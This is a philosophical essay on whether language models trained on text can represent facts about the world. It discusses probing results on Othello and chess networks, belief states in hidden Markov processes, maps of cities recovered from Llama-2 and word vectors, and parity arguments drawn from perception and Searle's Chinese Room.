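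It seems better to say that such a network represents the position, which the pegs and the dominoes share. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning they think relational structure captures completely, though they leave open whether capturing it counts as reference. A game position is more like the meaning of "and" than like uranium, so success with positions is weak evidence that a network could refer to uranium.

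### From games to ordinary language

People who use Othello as evidence of understanding have good reasons for starting with a small world. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues describe Othello as a simplified, rule-based world that allows controlled, interpretable experiments. They trained a model on board images as well as moves, which adds a second kind of input but not necessarily any information beyond the record of moves. Images generated from the moves, for example, would not show a disc that a player's sleeve had accidentally turned over.

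Beckmann and Queloz make a broader claim about language models. They describe a "state-of-the-world understanding", in which a model connects its internal features into a picture of the facts and updates it as things change. Such a model would write that Michael Jordan is a basketball player because it had linked the two concepts, not merely because the sentence is a likely string. If they are right, tracking a board is a small example of what language models also do with ordinary subjects.

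*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* holds that a system understands a property of a target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, connects to the target in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. Game dynamics make a good first case because the target is well defined. The paper is careful about the step from games to language, and separates whether a language model understands human language from whether this gives it any understanding of the world. These questions need different evidence, and an Othello network doesn't directly provide evidence for either.

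Others doubt that the step is possible at all. The forum post *computation chess and language in artificial intelligence* argues that chess suits symbolic search because it is bounded, whereas language has open-ended rules and a subject matter inseparable from bodily experience. Haugeland had made the related point that politics and courtship, which people sometimes call games, are not self-contained, because almost anything could turn out to matter. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, imagines a chess game in which White's remaining pieces form a heart, and asks whether the players are now more likely to marry. The game record contains everything relevant to the chess, but the rules of chess don't help answer that question.

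Cojocariu objects in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that training selects language models for linguistic adequacy, so any connection they have to the world comes from the people who rate their answers. The point about raters doesn't apply to the Othello network, because no one rated its moves. But the objection suggests that an account of reference that works for games might fail for a chatbot.

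The difference between the postal game and the café game helps show which results should carry over. Writing "f1b5" in a letter moves the bishop, but writing "The key is in the box" does not put the key there. If the key has fallen behind the sofa, the sentence is false, and a model could follow the text perfectly without finding out. Fiction is closer to the postal game, since a novelist can normally put a key in a box by writing that it is there. The Othello results should therefore carry over best to invented stories and text adventures, which is where researchers have looked for discourse states. They are a much poorer guide to news reports or medical notes, because a model might track perfectly what a patient's notes have established and still be wrong about the patient.

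The Othello experiments showed that training on next-token prediction can produce a network that computes a state and uses it. That result does not depend on how closed the subject is. Anyone who thinks this cannot happen with language needs a reason other than the training objective, and an obvious one is that language is open. But if no record covers everything that ordinary texts are about, then the preceding tokens do not fix the state of the world, and the objection's first premise is false in the cases that matter most.

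## Facts that a single text leaves open

The effect on the objection is easiest to see when a text leaves only one fact open. Suppose a bag holds two coins. The first lands heads 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it three times and writes down "heads, heads, tails".

The first coin gives this record with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The coins were equally likely at the start, so the probability that the person picked the first one is

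0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8

| Record so far | Probability of the first coin | Probability that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| heads, heads | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The record and the contents of the bag determine the figure of 0.8, but not which coin was used. If thousands of people did the same thing, about a fifth of the records reading "heads, heads, tails" would come from the second coin. The record reduces the uncertainty about the coin from one bit to 0.72 bits, whereas the moves of an Othello game leave no uncertainty about the board. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the whole record from a model's vectors and still not know which coin was used.

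The coin is a *hidden fact*, meaning that it helped produce the text but cannot be determined with certainty from it. A model trained on many such records could do no better than an estimate of 0.8, which it would compute from the input. The objection's first premise is false here, as it was for an opening that is legal under two sets of Othello rules.

When the same coin is flipped throughout, a longer text all but settles which coin it is. Each head multiplies the odds on the first coin by four, and each tail divides them by four, so 16 heads and 4 tails make the odds about 17 million to one. An objector might say that longer texts all but settle their other hidden facts too, but the odds grow this way only because the coin stays the same.

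### Belief states

Suppose that after every flip there is a 10% chance that someone swaps the coin for the other one. Old flips then become less informative, and no record is long enough to make the current coin certain. The order of the flips also matters. After "heads, heads, tails", the probability that the next flip uses the first coin is 0.55. After "tails, heads, heads", it is 0.77. Without swaps, it would be 0.8 in both cases.

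This is a simple hidden Markov process, in which a hidden state changes at random and affects which token appears. The *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If η is a row of these probabilities, the belief state after a new token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, starting in one hidden state, produces x and ends in a given state. For heads, the entry for staying with the first coin is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The bold **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

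The formula serves the same purpose as the update rule in Othello, except that it updates a spread of possibilities rather than a single board. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues point out in *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) that for an ideally trained model of chess or Othello the spread shrinks to a single board, while in poker it stays wide because other players' cards are hidden. The first premise therefore describes only the special case in which one possibility remains.

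The evidence from poker is fairly weak. Researchers trained a model on more than two million simulated hands and used a nonlinear probe to estimate a player's chance of winning when the text hid everyone else's cards. The probe's estimates correlated with simulation results at 0.59. The signal was strongest in the model's earliest layers, so the probe may have computed much of the estimate itself.

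### A predicted shape

With three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process called Mess3, which resembles the coins with swaps. At each step, it stays in its current state 90% of the time and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then produces the token that matches the state it is now in 85% of the time. The belief states that its token sequences can produce form a fractal inside the triangle.

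The researchers trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-number vectors to the correct belief states. The mapped vectors formed the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

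In Mess3, the belief state and the next-token probabilities carry the same information, so the fractal might only reflect the model's next-token predictions. The two differ in a second process, which repeatedly produces two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. A reader who starts partway through does not know which bits are the random ones. Many of the process's 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions further ahead. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This structure was present in all the layers combined but not in any single layer.

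Shai and colleagues note that perfect prediction does not require a linear form here either, since a hand-built transformer solves the exclusive-or task without one. They had not tested how a model updates its beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked this out for a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. Unlike the formula above, which takes one token at a time, that transformer's attention component adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with less weight on more distant ones. A later component turns the sum into approximately the correct belief state.

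Real texts involve many hidden facts at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five hidden processes into a single stream of 432 possible tokens, none of which showed that it had five parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. The trained network used about 10. The beliefs again matched next-token predictions, so the result shows how the network organises the information, but not whether it predicts beyond the next token.

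### How much comes from training

A belief state is a function of the tokens, so a probe might compute it from a record of recent tokens, just as it might compute an Othello board from stored moves. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested this with transformers trained on processes with four hidden states. Linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.93 when the tokens gave clear evidence about the hidden state and 0.78 when they gave very little. But probes on untrained transformers and probes given only the last four tokens did about as well.

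Interventions in the same study gave some support to the idea that the trained networks used the hidden state. When the evidence was clear, replacing a vector with the average for a chosen state moved the predictions towards those for that state, while using the average for a wrong state made the match worse. The effect shrank as the evidence became less clear and almost disappeared in the hardest case.

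The result depends on the process. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered the belief state better from four-layer transformers trained on other hidden Markov processes than from an untrained network or the last eight tokens. This held even for parts of the belief state that make no difference to the next token.

### Larger models and more natural text

In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on records like those in the original two-coin case, which has no swaps, and on records from bags with many different coins. When a network trained on many coins is given flips of a fair coin, its predictions should at first get worse, because the first few flips suggest a biased coin, and then improve. The transformers' errors followed this predicted curve, though the experiment did not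 look inside the networks. The researchers suggest that ordinary text has the same structure at several levels, since a reader has to work out its language, genre, author and attitude.

General-purpose language models estimate a coin's bias less exactly. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that the models often start with poor assumptions about a coin but update those assumptions roughly as they should. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 flips of each coin. Their estimates usually moved in the right direction, but larger models often became far too confident.

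In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each of six large language models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them invented for the study. The models had not been trained on these processes, so they had to infer both the process and its current state from the prompt. Linear probes of the models' internal vectors recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the vectors contained more information about the belief state than a linear probe could recover from the correct next-token probabilities.

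Balcells and colleagues then edited the last ten positions to represent belief states from a different string. In the later layers, this edit made the predictions fit the new belief state better than the one that the actual letters supported. Inserting random belief states did not have this effect. However, a belief state includes the information needed to predict the next token, and that information alone might explain the change. They leave open whether the rest of the belief state influences later predictions.

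In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking documents rather than strings of letters, and added one of eight directions to the model's activity at each token. The active direction was the hidden state, which usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens and then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model on the documents alone.

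The text did not fully determine the current state, since even an ideal observer with full access to the writing model and the rules for changing direction could identify it only 76.2% of the time. A linear probe on the smaller model was right 57.7% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Another model, trained on text in which the state could jump anywhere on the ring, reached about 52% on the same documents. Most of the accuracy therefore came from each state's effect on the wording, and only a little from information about which states follow which.

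Jerpelea's hidden state was artificial. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether similar structures arise for the hidden variables of natural language, such as a passage's kind of discourse.

### How good are the players?

A chess player's Elo rating is a naturally occurring hidden fact. It summarises results from many games, and a strong player can have a bad day, so the moves of one game cannot determine it. The training games for Karvonen's chess networks did not include ratings, so Karvonen tested whether, between turns 25 and 35, linear probes could estimate White's rating.

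The estimates were off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. That gap is hard to judge because most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle would usually be close. Karvonen therefore also trained probes to separate players below 1550 from those above 2050. On the 16-layer network, the probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% with random weights. On an 8-layer network, the figures were 88.6% and 70.2%.

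To test whether the networks used this information, Karvonen computed their average activity over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "skill" direction. The networks then played against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level, with the direction added, subtracted or left alone, for 5,000 games in each condition.

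| Win rate (%) | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The skill probe classified 99.4% of the games that began with random moves as low-skill. A network that predicts moves will play badly if it represents the players as weak. Adding the skill direction restored much of the lost strength. Evidently the network could play better than it had been playing, and the random moves had led it to predict the moves of weak players.

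An objector could say that the network tracks only the quality of the moves so far, which the transcript determines. The probe cannot rule this out, because move quality and rating are correlated. But the edits changed the quality of later moves, which were not yet in the transcript. Past quality helps a predictor mainly as evidence of how the players will continue, which the transcript leaves open.

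Language models may not estimate facts about the people who write ordinary text in the same way. Garg re-examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the chat model Llama-2-Chat-13B. A simple classifier that used only the wording did about as well. For age, both scored 0.98. The conversations had been written to display these traits, so this result does not show that the model lacks a representation of its users, but the probes' accuracy is not evidence that it has one.

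### The probability is still a function of the text

The objector can reply that the probability of 0.8 is still a function of the text, even if the text leaves the fact about the coin open. This is true, but it weakens the claim from "fixed by the input" to "computed from the input". The weaker claim holds for any deterministic model, so it cannot separate form from meaning. A forecast of tomorrow's rain is about the rain even though it is computed from today's measurements.

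After this retreat, the objector also can no longer compare recovering a world state to counting brackets. Anyone can check a bracket count by rereading the string, but checking which coin produced "heads, heads, tails" requires looking at the coin.

The record also does not determine the probability by itself. If the person had picked the first coin with probability one in ten, the same three flips would give a probability of 0.31 instead of 0.8. A model has to learn the starting odds from its training, much as the Othello networks had to learn the update rule.

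A better reply is that the estimate is about the rest of the text. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same statistics, and that a belief state keeps only what is needed to predict future tokens. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) adds that networks can find representations with far fewer dimensions than a conventional description of the hidden states would need. On this view, "probably the first coin" is shorthand for "heads will probably be common from here on".

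The objection is partly right. A network can learn about a hidden fact only to the extent that the fact affects the text. If the first coin is red, a network trained on lists of flips can't learn its colour, and training on flips from a computer simulation of two coins would produce the same network. The theory of prediction also gives a reason to expect belief states in a system with no grasp of what a coin is, so finding them is weak evidence of understanding.

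But the first premise still fails under this reply, because the preceding tokens don't determine the rest of the text either. The reply also broadens the third premise, which must now count anything that helps to predict tokens as form, whether or not the tokens determine it. Suppose someone gathers from a friend's letters that the friend is ill, and expects shorter letters to follow. By the new standard, that inference would be only a matter of form. The objector can answer that the reader also knows what illness is. That would be a good answer, but it is Bender and Koller's complaint about what a text-only model lacks, which does not depend on whether the state is a function of the input.

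## Geography and time spread over a whole corpus

The name of a city contains hardly any evidence about where the city is, whereas each record in the coin example contained some evidence about the coin that produced it. Someone who read the prompt "Malmö is" and had never seen the name before could only guess the city's latitude from the spelling. If a probe can read the latitude from a model's vectors, the model must have learned it in training. A few training texts state it outright, since encyclopedia articles about cities often give coordinates, but much of the information may be spread over thousands of texts that never mention latitude.

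### How a corpus can carry a map

Copenhagen and Malmö are in different countries, but people often write about the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) uses this example to explain how text can reflect geography. Other pairs of cities are mentioned together because they share a municipality, a natural disaster or a development project. A single mention reveals little, but over a large corpus, the names of nearby places tend to appear together more often than the names of distant ones.

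Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, stand in that order around a lake. A score measures how much more often two names appear together than they would by chance.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The average score is 1. Subtracting it leaves 1 for a town with itself, 0 for neighbours and −1 for towns on opposite shores. If A has the coordinates (1, 0), B (0, 1), C (−1, 0) and D (0, −1), multiplying two towns' matching coordinates and adding the results gives their adjusted score. For A and C, this is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = −1. On a graph, the towns form a square in the same order as they sit around the lake, although the scores recorded only how often their names appeared together. Rotating or reflecting the square would not change the products, so the scores do not determine which way is north.

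Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods for turning words into vectors, do something similar for a whole vocabulary. They give each word one list of numbers, whatever sentence it appears in, based on which words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out what happens when the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the distance between the things they name:

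P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

Here P(i, j) is how often words i and j appear near each other, P(i) and P(j) are how often each appears overall, and C is some function of distance. They proved that the numbers in the vectors for evenly spaced items, such as months or years, then rise and fall in waves along the underlying scale, and that the slowest waves contribute the most. The slowest waves put the months in a circle and historical years along an open curve, and they make a position on the scale easy for a linear probe to read. US states are not evenly spaced, so the proof doesn't cover them, but a numerical version of the theory reproduced the main patterns in both word vectors and a large language model. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and uses it to explain why vectors for musical chords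 form the circle of fifths.

The geometry doesn't depend on a few especially informative sentences. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from counts based on English Wikipedia, and the resulting vectors still put the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out the ambiguous word "May".) The rest of the vocabulary is enough to reconstruct the calendar because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more with "August".

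Researchers knew long before large language models that text carries geographic information. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the approximate layout of large US cities from newspaper text with latent semantic analysis, an early method for comparing words by the contexts they share. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later did much the same for Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Liétard and colleagues tested several language models from 2018 and 2019 on 3,527 cities. The average error of their probes was 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, often small enough to identify the right continent but not much more. Word2Vec did about as well as the language models.

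### A map inside Llama-2

With larger models, the maps became much more accurate. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people and works through Meta's Llama-2 models and saved the vector for the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict a location or date from the vector. The table shows how well the probes did with the largest model, Llama-2-70b, on names they had not seen. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

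| Names | Number | What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
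| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, so the information was already linearly readable. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before it made the fit worse.

A probe can fit well even if the model has no map and records only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn each country's latitude from its own training labels and put every city in the middle of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training probes with all the places in one country left out, then testing them on that country. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to a given place's true location than that place's own predicted position was. For Llama-2-70b, the average error rose from 0.071 to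 0.164 when the country was left out, still far below the 0.5 expected by chance. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119).

The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. This would be expected if the model's vectors contain a layout of places, like the square of towns around the lake, and labels are needed to convert that layout into latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because the model might instead record a hierarchy of regions larger than countries.

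They also found single neurons whose activity tracked location or date, though the neurons had been trained only through next-token prediction. When they set one "space neuron" in the smallest Llama-2 model to zero, some of the largest losses came where the text was about to name a continent, as in "one of the oldest cities in Europe". When they fixed a "time neuron" at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out. They intervened on only two neurons of each kind, but the results suggest that the model was using those neurons.

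### Correlation and cities in the Atlantic

An early version of the paper said that language models learn "literal world models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but rejected that conclusion, arguing that correlating cities' locations with what people say about them is no substitute for a map. He pointed out that Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, and that the probe's map put many North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. The final version of the paper claims only that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

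Marcus also quoted two arguments from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, one of which proposes a test. The test is to ask the model for the distance between a city that the map wrongly puts in the Atlantic and a city that it puts in the right place. If the answer doesn't reflect the error, the model is probably not using the map. Davis expected the model to fail this test. It is a good test of whether the model uses the map that the probe recovers, but the misplaced cities may be the probe's mistakes. A model could have a more accurate map than a single linear probe can read, and it would then give the right distance by using that map.

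Davis also argued that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, as if the model did not know that the two ends meet. But the line came from the labels that Gurnee and Tegmark gave their probes. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) instead trained linear probes on a Llama-3 model to predict each place's position in three dimensions, and the probes recovered a globe. The average error, measured straight through the Earth, was 535 miles after jacob_drori removed about 7,000 places whose country the model could not name. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, the labels affect what a probe appears to find.

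### The same information in simple word vectors

Marcus's complaint about correlation suggests comparing Llama-2 with word vectors that record only co-occurrence. If those vectors contain a similar map, finding one in Llama-2 is poor evidence that Llama-2 has anything more. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, trained linear probes on GloVe and Word2Vec vectors for 100 large cities and 194 historical figures.

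| Target | GloVe fit | Word2Vec fit |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Longitude | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Average temperature | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Elevation | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Income per person | −2.58 | −0.97 |
| Population | −2.96 | −1.77 |
| Birth year of historical figures | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.71 to 0.87 for city coordinates, which leaves out the 0.66 for latitude with Word2Vec. The predicted birth years were off by about 350 years on average, so the probes could tell ancient figures from modern ones but could not date them precisely. A negative fit is worse than always guessing the average. Barenholtz takes the failures for elevation, income and population as a sign that the probes find only properties that shape which words appear together, and cannot extract arbitrary facts about a city.

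The failures may support only a weaker conclusion. Liétard and colleagues could partly predict city populations from Word2Vec vectors, using thousands of cities instead of 100. With 80 cities for training and 300 numbers per city, a probe can easily miss a weak pattern, and Barenholtz accepts that the information might still be in the vectors.

Much of the latitude information was tied to country names. Barenholtz took the vectors for 68 country names, found the 20 main directions in which they vary, and removed those directions from the city vectors. The fit for latitude in GloVe fell from 0.71 to 0.30, while removing 20 random directions lowered it far less. Temperature depended more on words for climate. Warm cities had vectors closer to "dengue" and "coconut", and cold cities had vectors closer to "skiing" but also to "chemist" and "violinist".

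Longitude, by contrast, fell only from 0.78 to 0.64 without the country directions, and to about 0.70 when Barenholtz removed the directions for six groups of words together. Barenholtz suggests that longitude depends on which city names appear together, which would make it more like the towns around the lake than like a list of countries.

The two studies are hard to compare because their data differ. Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places include lakes, railway stations and obscure towns, while Barenholtz's 100 cities are mostly famous ones. Barenholtz argues that the smaller dataset makes the comparison conservative, since a probe usually does better with more examples. But famous cities appear in far more texts, so their vectors should be more accurate, which would raise the probe's score. Barenholtz's test sets also had only about 20 cities each. We would need GloVe's score on the same 39,585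 places to know how much of the 0.91 comes from simple co-occurrence. Liétard and colleagues made a matched comparison and found little difference, but their models were far smaller than Llama-2-70b.

### The objection moves to the corpus

An objector can use these results to revise the first premise. The model's map is a function of the corpus, which more or less determines where Malmö is, even though the prompt does not. On this view, patterns in a corpus are form, so a map inside the model still shows only skill with form.

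This version of the objection has better support in one respect than the original did for Othello. Work on word vectors shows that even a very simple learner gets a rough map, and Karkada and colleagues explain why. A rough map is therefore likely even if the model has learned only form, so finding one should barely change anyone's odds. The criterion of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doesn't account for this. It counts the map as "learned" because the spelling of "Malmö" doesn't give its latitude, although a much simpler learner could have got most of the map from the same texts. A more accurate map than word vectors can provide would be better evidence.

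But the corpus has this structure because the world does. If engineers had built the bridge from Copenhagen to some other town, people would have written about that town instead. Even the text of *The Lord of the Rings* has a map in it because Tolkien drew one and made the story fit it. So "it comes from the corpus" is a misleading alternative to "it comes from the world", because the texts are how facts about the world reached the model.

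That explains where the map came from, but the model may still exploit only the structure of the text. Williams makes this precise by giving two ways a model's vectors could match the world without representing it. The match could be a coincidence. Or the vectors could match the statistics of the text, which in turn match the world, and only the match with the text would explain why the model predicts well.

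Coincidence is implausible here because probes work on places they were not trained on, they do so in several families of models, and a theory predicts the result. The other explanation is a serious possibility, and Karkada and colleagues practically describe it. In their account, distance affects how often names appear together, and those frequencies determine the vectors.

To separate the two, researchers need cases where the text statistics don't match the world. London and New York are about 5,600 kilometres apart, but people presumably mention them together far more often than most pairs of cities at that distance. Williams proposes editing a model's activity to fit the world better, separately editing it to fit the text statistics better, and seeing which edit helps more with the model's task. In this case, the first edit would set the two cities at their true distance and the second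 would bring them closer together.

The errors in a map might also help distinguish between the explanations. Barenholtz found that GloVe and Word2Vec make some of the same mistakes, such as putting Buenos Aires too near the centre of the map, and suggests that these come from the text. If Llama-2 misplaced the same cities in the same way, this would favour the second explanation. However, the type of linear probe used in both studies tends to pull predictions towards the average, so the probe could cause some of the shared errors.

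### Do models use their maps?

The experiment most similar to Williams's is an earlier one by Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*. They gave a small language model, GPT-Neo, prompts that named a place and ended "is located in the country of". Halfway through the network, they edited the vector for the place to move the location predicted by a probe closer to the true one or further from it. Moving it further away reduced accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to almost zero. Moving it closer raised accuracy by only 0.18 points, perhaps because the model was already as accurate as it could be.

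They also came close to carrying out Davis's test. They edited the vector for Tokyo so that the probe would place it in Buenos Aires, then used a separate classifier to read the country from the model's last layer. The edit raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, but not by enough to change the answer.

These results show that something in the edited vectors matters for naming countries, but not that it is a location. A direction that changes a city's latitude will probably also change how strongly the vector indicates particular countries, so the edit might have damaged a simple record that Tokyo is in Japan. Williams adds that Chen and colleagues never tried the rival edit, towards the statistics of the text, so there is nothing to compare the effect with.

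More recent work has not settled the question either. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) recovers the coordinates of Manhattan's intersections from a model's representations with a fit of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained model, but does not show that the model uses those coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark found in early tests that their models struggled with basic questions about space and time unless the models reasoned in several steps.

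The evidence that models use their spatial representations is better when the prompt itself gives the positions. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and changed the relation that a model expressed by adding a direction to its activity. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also changed models' answers to spatial problems by editing their activity, but found that the spatial information was fragmented and had only a weak influence on decisions. Both studies stated the arrangement in the input, so they provide little evidence about a map learned from a corpus.

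The calendar is a more useful case. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use the circle of months to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. In their theory, how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are. April and June are both five months from November, so co-occurrence alone cannot explain why a model answers "April". The model must also have learned which way the year runs.

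The model could have learned that from other texts, and an objector can include those texts in "the structure of the text". But this makes the objection much weaker. If the structure of the text means only which words appear near each other, it is a real alternative to a map, and experiments can test it. If it means everything stated or implied in the corpus about when and where things are, no experiment on a text-only model could count against the objection. The structure would then include the fact that Malmö lies across the water from Copenhagen, and an objector who calls that "form" needs an argument.

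## Whether the objection would also count against perception

Someone standing on the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö sees it because light reaches the retina. Like a language model, the brain computes its representations from an input, in this case from that light, signals from the other senses and the state the brain was already in. If a representation computed from an input could only be about that input, the brain's representation could not be about the bridge, and the person would not be seeing it.

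This is an argument by parity, which takes a standard proposed for language models and applies it to people:

1. A brain computes whatever it represents from sensory signals and its own earlier state.
2. If a state computed from an input could be about nothing except that input, people would perceive only their own sensory signals.
3. People perceive bridges, cups and each other.
4. So a state computed from an input can be about something else.

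Random noise in the nerves doesn't affect the first step, because noise carries no information about the bridge. A sceptic could reject the third step by saying that people perceive only their own sensations, but that would put people and language models in the same position, and the objection depends on a difference between them.

### Versions of the argument

*Meaning Versus Information, Prediction Versus Memory, and Question Versus Answer* (2021) describes an observer shut in a room with blinking lights and no way to find out what they mean. Later visual areas of the brain are in the same position relative to V1, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. If the observer can't interpret the lights, those areas can't interpret V1 either, and "one should be blind", which the paper calls absurd. Its solution is to let the observer act, which is one of the proposed differences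 discussed below.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point with an imaginary brain implant, the *sensorigraph*, that records everything a person senses and does from birth. A network trained on recordings from millions of people learns to predict the next few seconds of each recording. Unlike Bender and Koller's octopus, this network has data on how coconuts look and feel. But it never touches a coconut, and like a language model it learns only from data that people produced by interacting with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but consider this a difference of degree.

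Both versions are replies to the complaint that a system has no direct contact with the world. The objection about world states is a different complaint, but when it relies on a model computing its states from tokens, the same reply works against it.

### Searle's answer to the robot reply

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching one string of symbols to another. He follows the rules and produces answers that outsiders can't tell from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

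According to the robot reply, the program would understand if it had a body, receiving images from a television camera and controlling a robot's arms and legs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* presents this as the idea that symbols get their meaning from causal relations with the things they apply to. Searle first points out that accepting this reply means giving up the claim that thinking is only manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the robot's limbs. He knows neither fact, so the camera signals are only more symbols to him.

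Proponents of the parity argument ask why the same isn't true of signals in the optic nerve. Supporters of what Searle calls the brain simulator reply had already put a version of this question to him. They imagined a program that copies the firing of every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and asked whether anyone who denied that the program understood Chinese would also have to deny that the speaker did. Searle replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system gives the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle thinks that a simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states, which depends on its biology. He allows that other materials might have the same power.

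Searle can therefore say that people see and the robot doesn't. But this doesn't support the objection about world states, because the difference he relies on has nothing to do with the input. A person and a robot could receive the same light and perform the same computation on it, and on his view only the person would see. He would also deny understanding to a program whose input didn't determine most facts about the world. If Searle is right, an Othello network understands nothing because it is a program, whether or not the moves determine the board.

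### Two objects with the same image

The comparison with perception therefore defeats the claim that a state computed from an input cannot have content. It does not answer the claim about states *fixed* by the input, because a sensory signal does not fix the scene that produced it.

Suppose an object 1 metre tall stands 10 metres from an observer. The height of its image on the retina is roughly

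image height = 17 mm × object height / distance

where 17 mm is the approximate distance from the eye's optical centre to the retina. The image is 1.7 mm tall. An object 2 metres tall at 20 metres has the same ratio of height to distance, so its image is also 1.7 mm tall. If the objects have the same shape and colouring, one motionless eye can't tell them apart. The image is equally likely in both cases, so the odds on the taller object are the same after the observer looks as they were before.

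A second eye helps distinguish the two cases, because with eyes 6.3 cm apart, the lines of sight to the object meet at an angle of about 0.36 degrees in the first case and 0.18 degrees in the second. But a stereoscopic display could send either pair of images to the eyes from a screen a few centimetres away, so extra signals rule out only some scenes.

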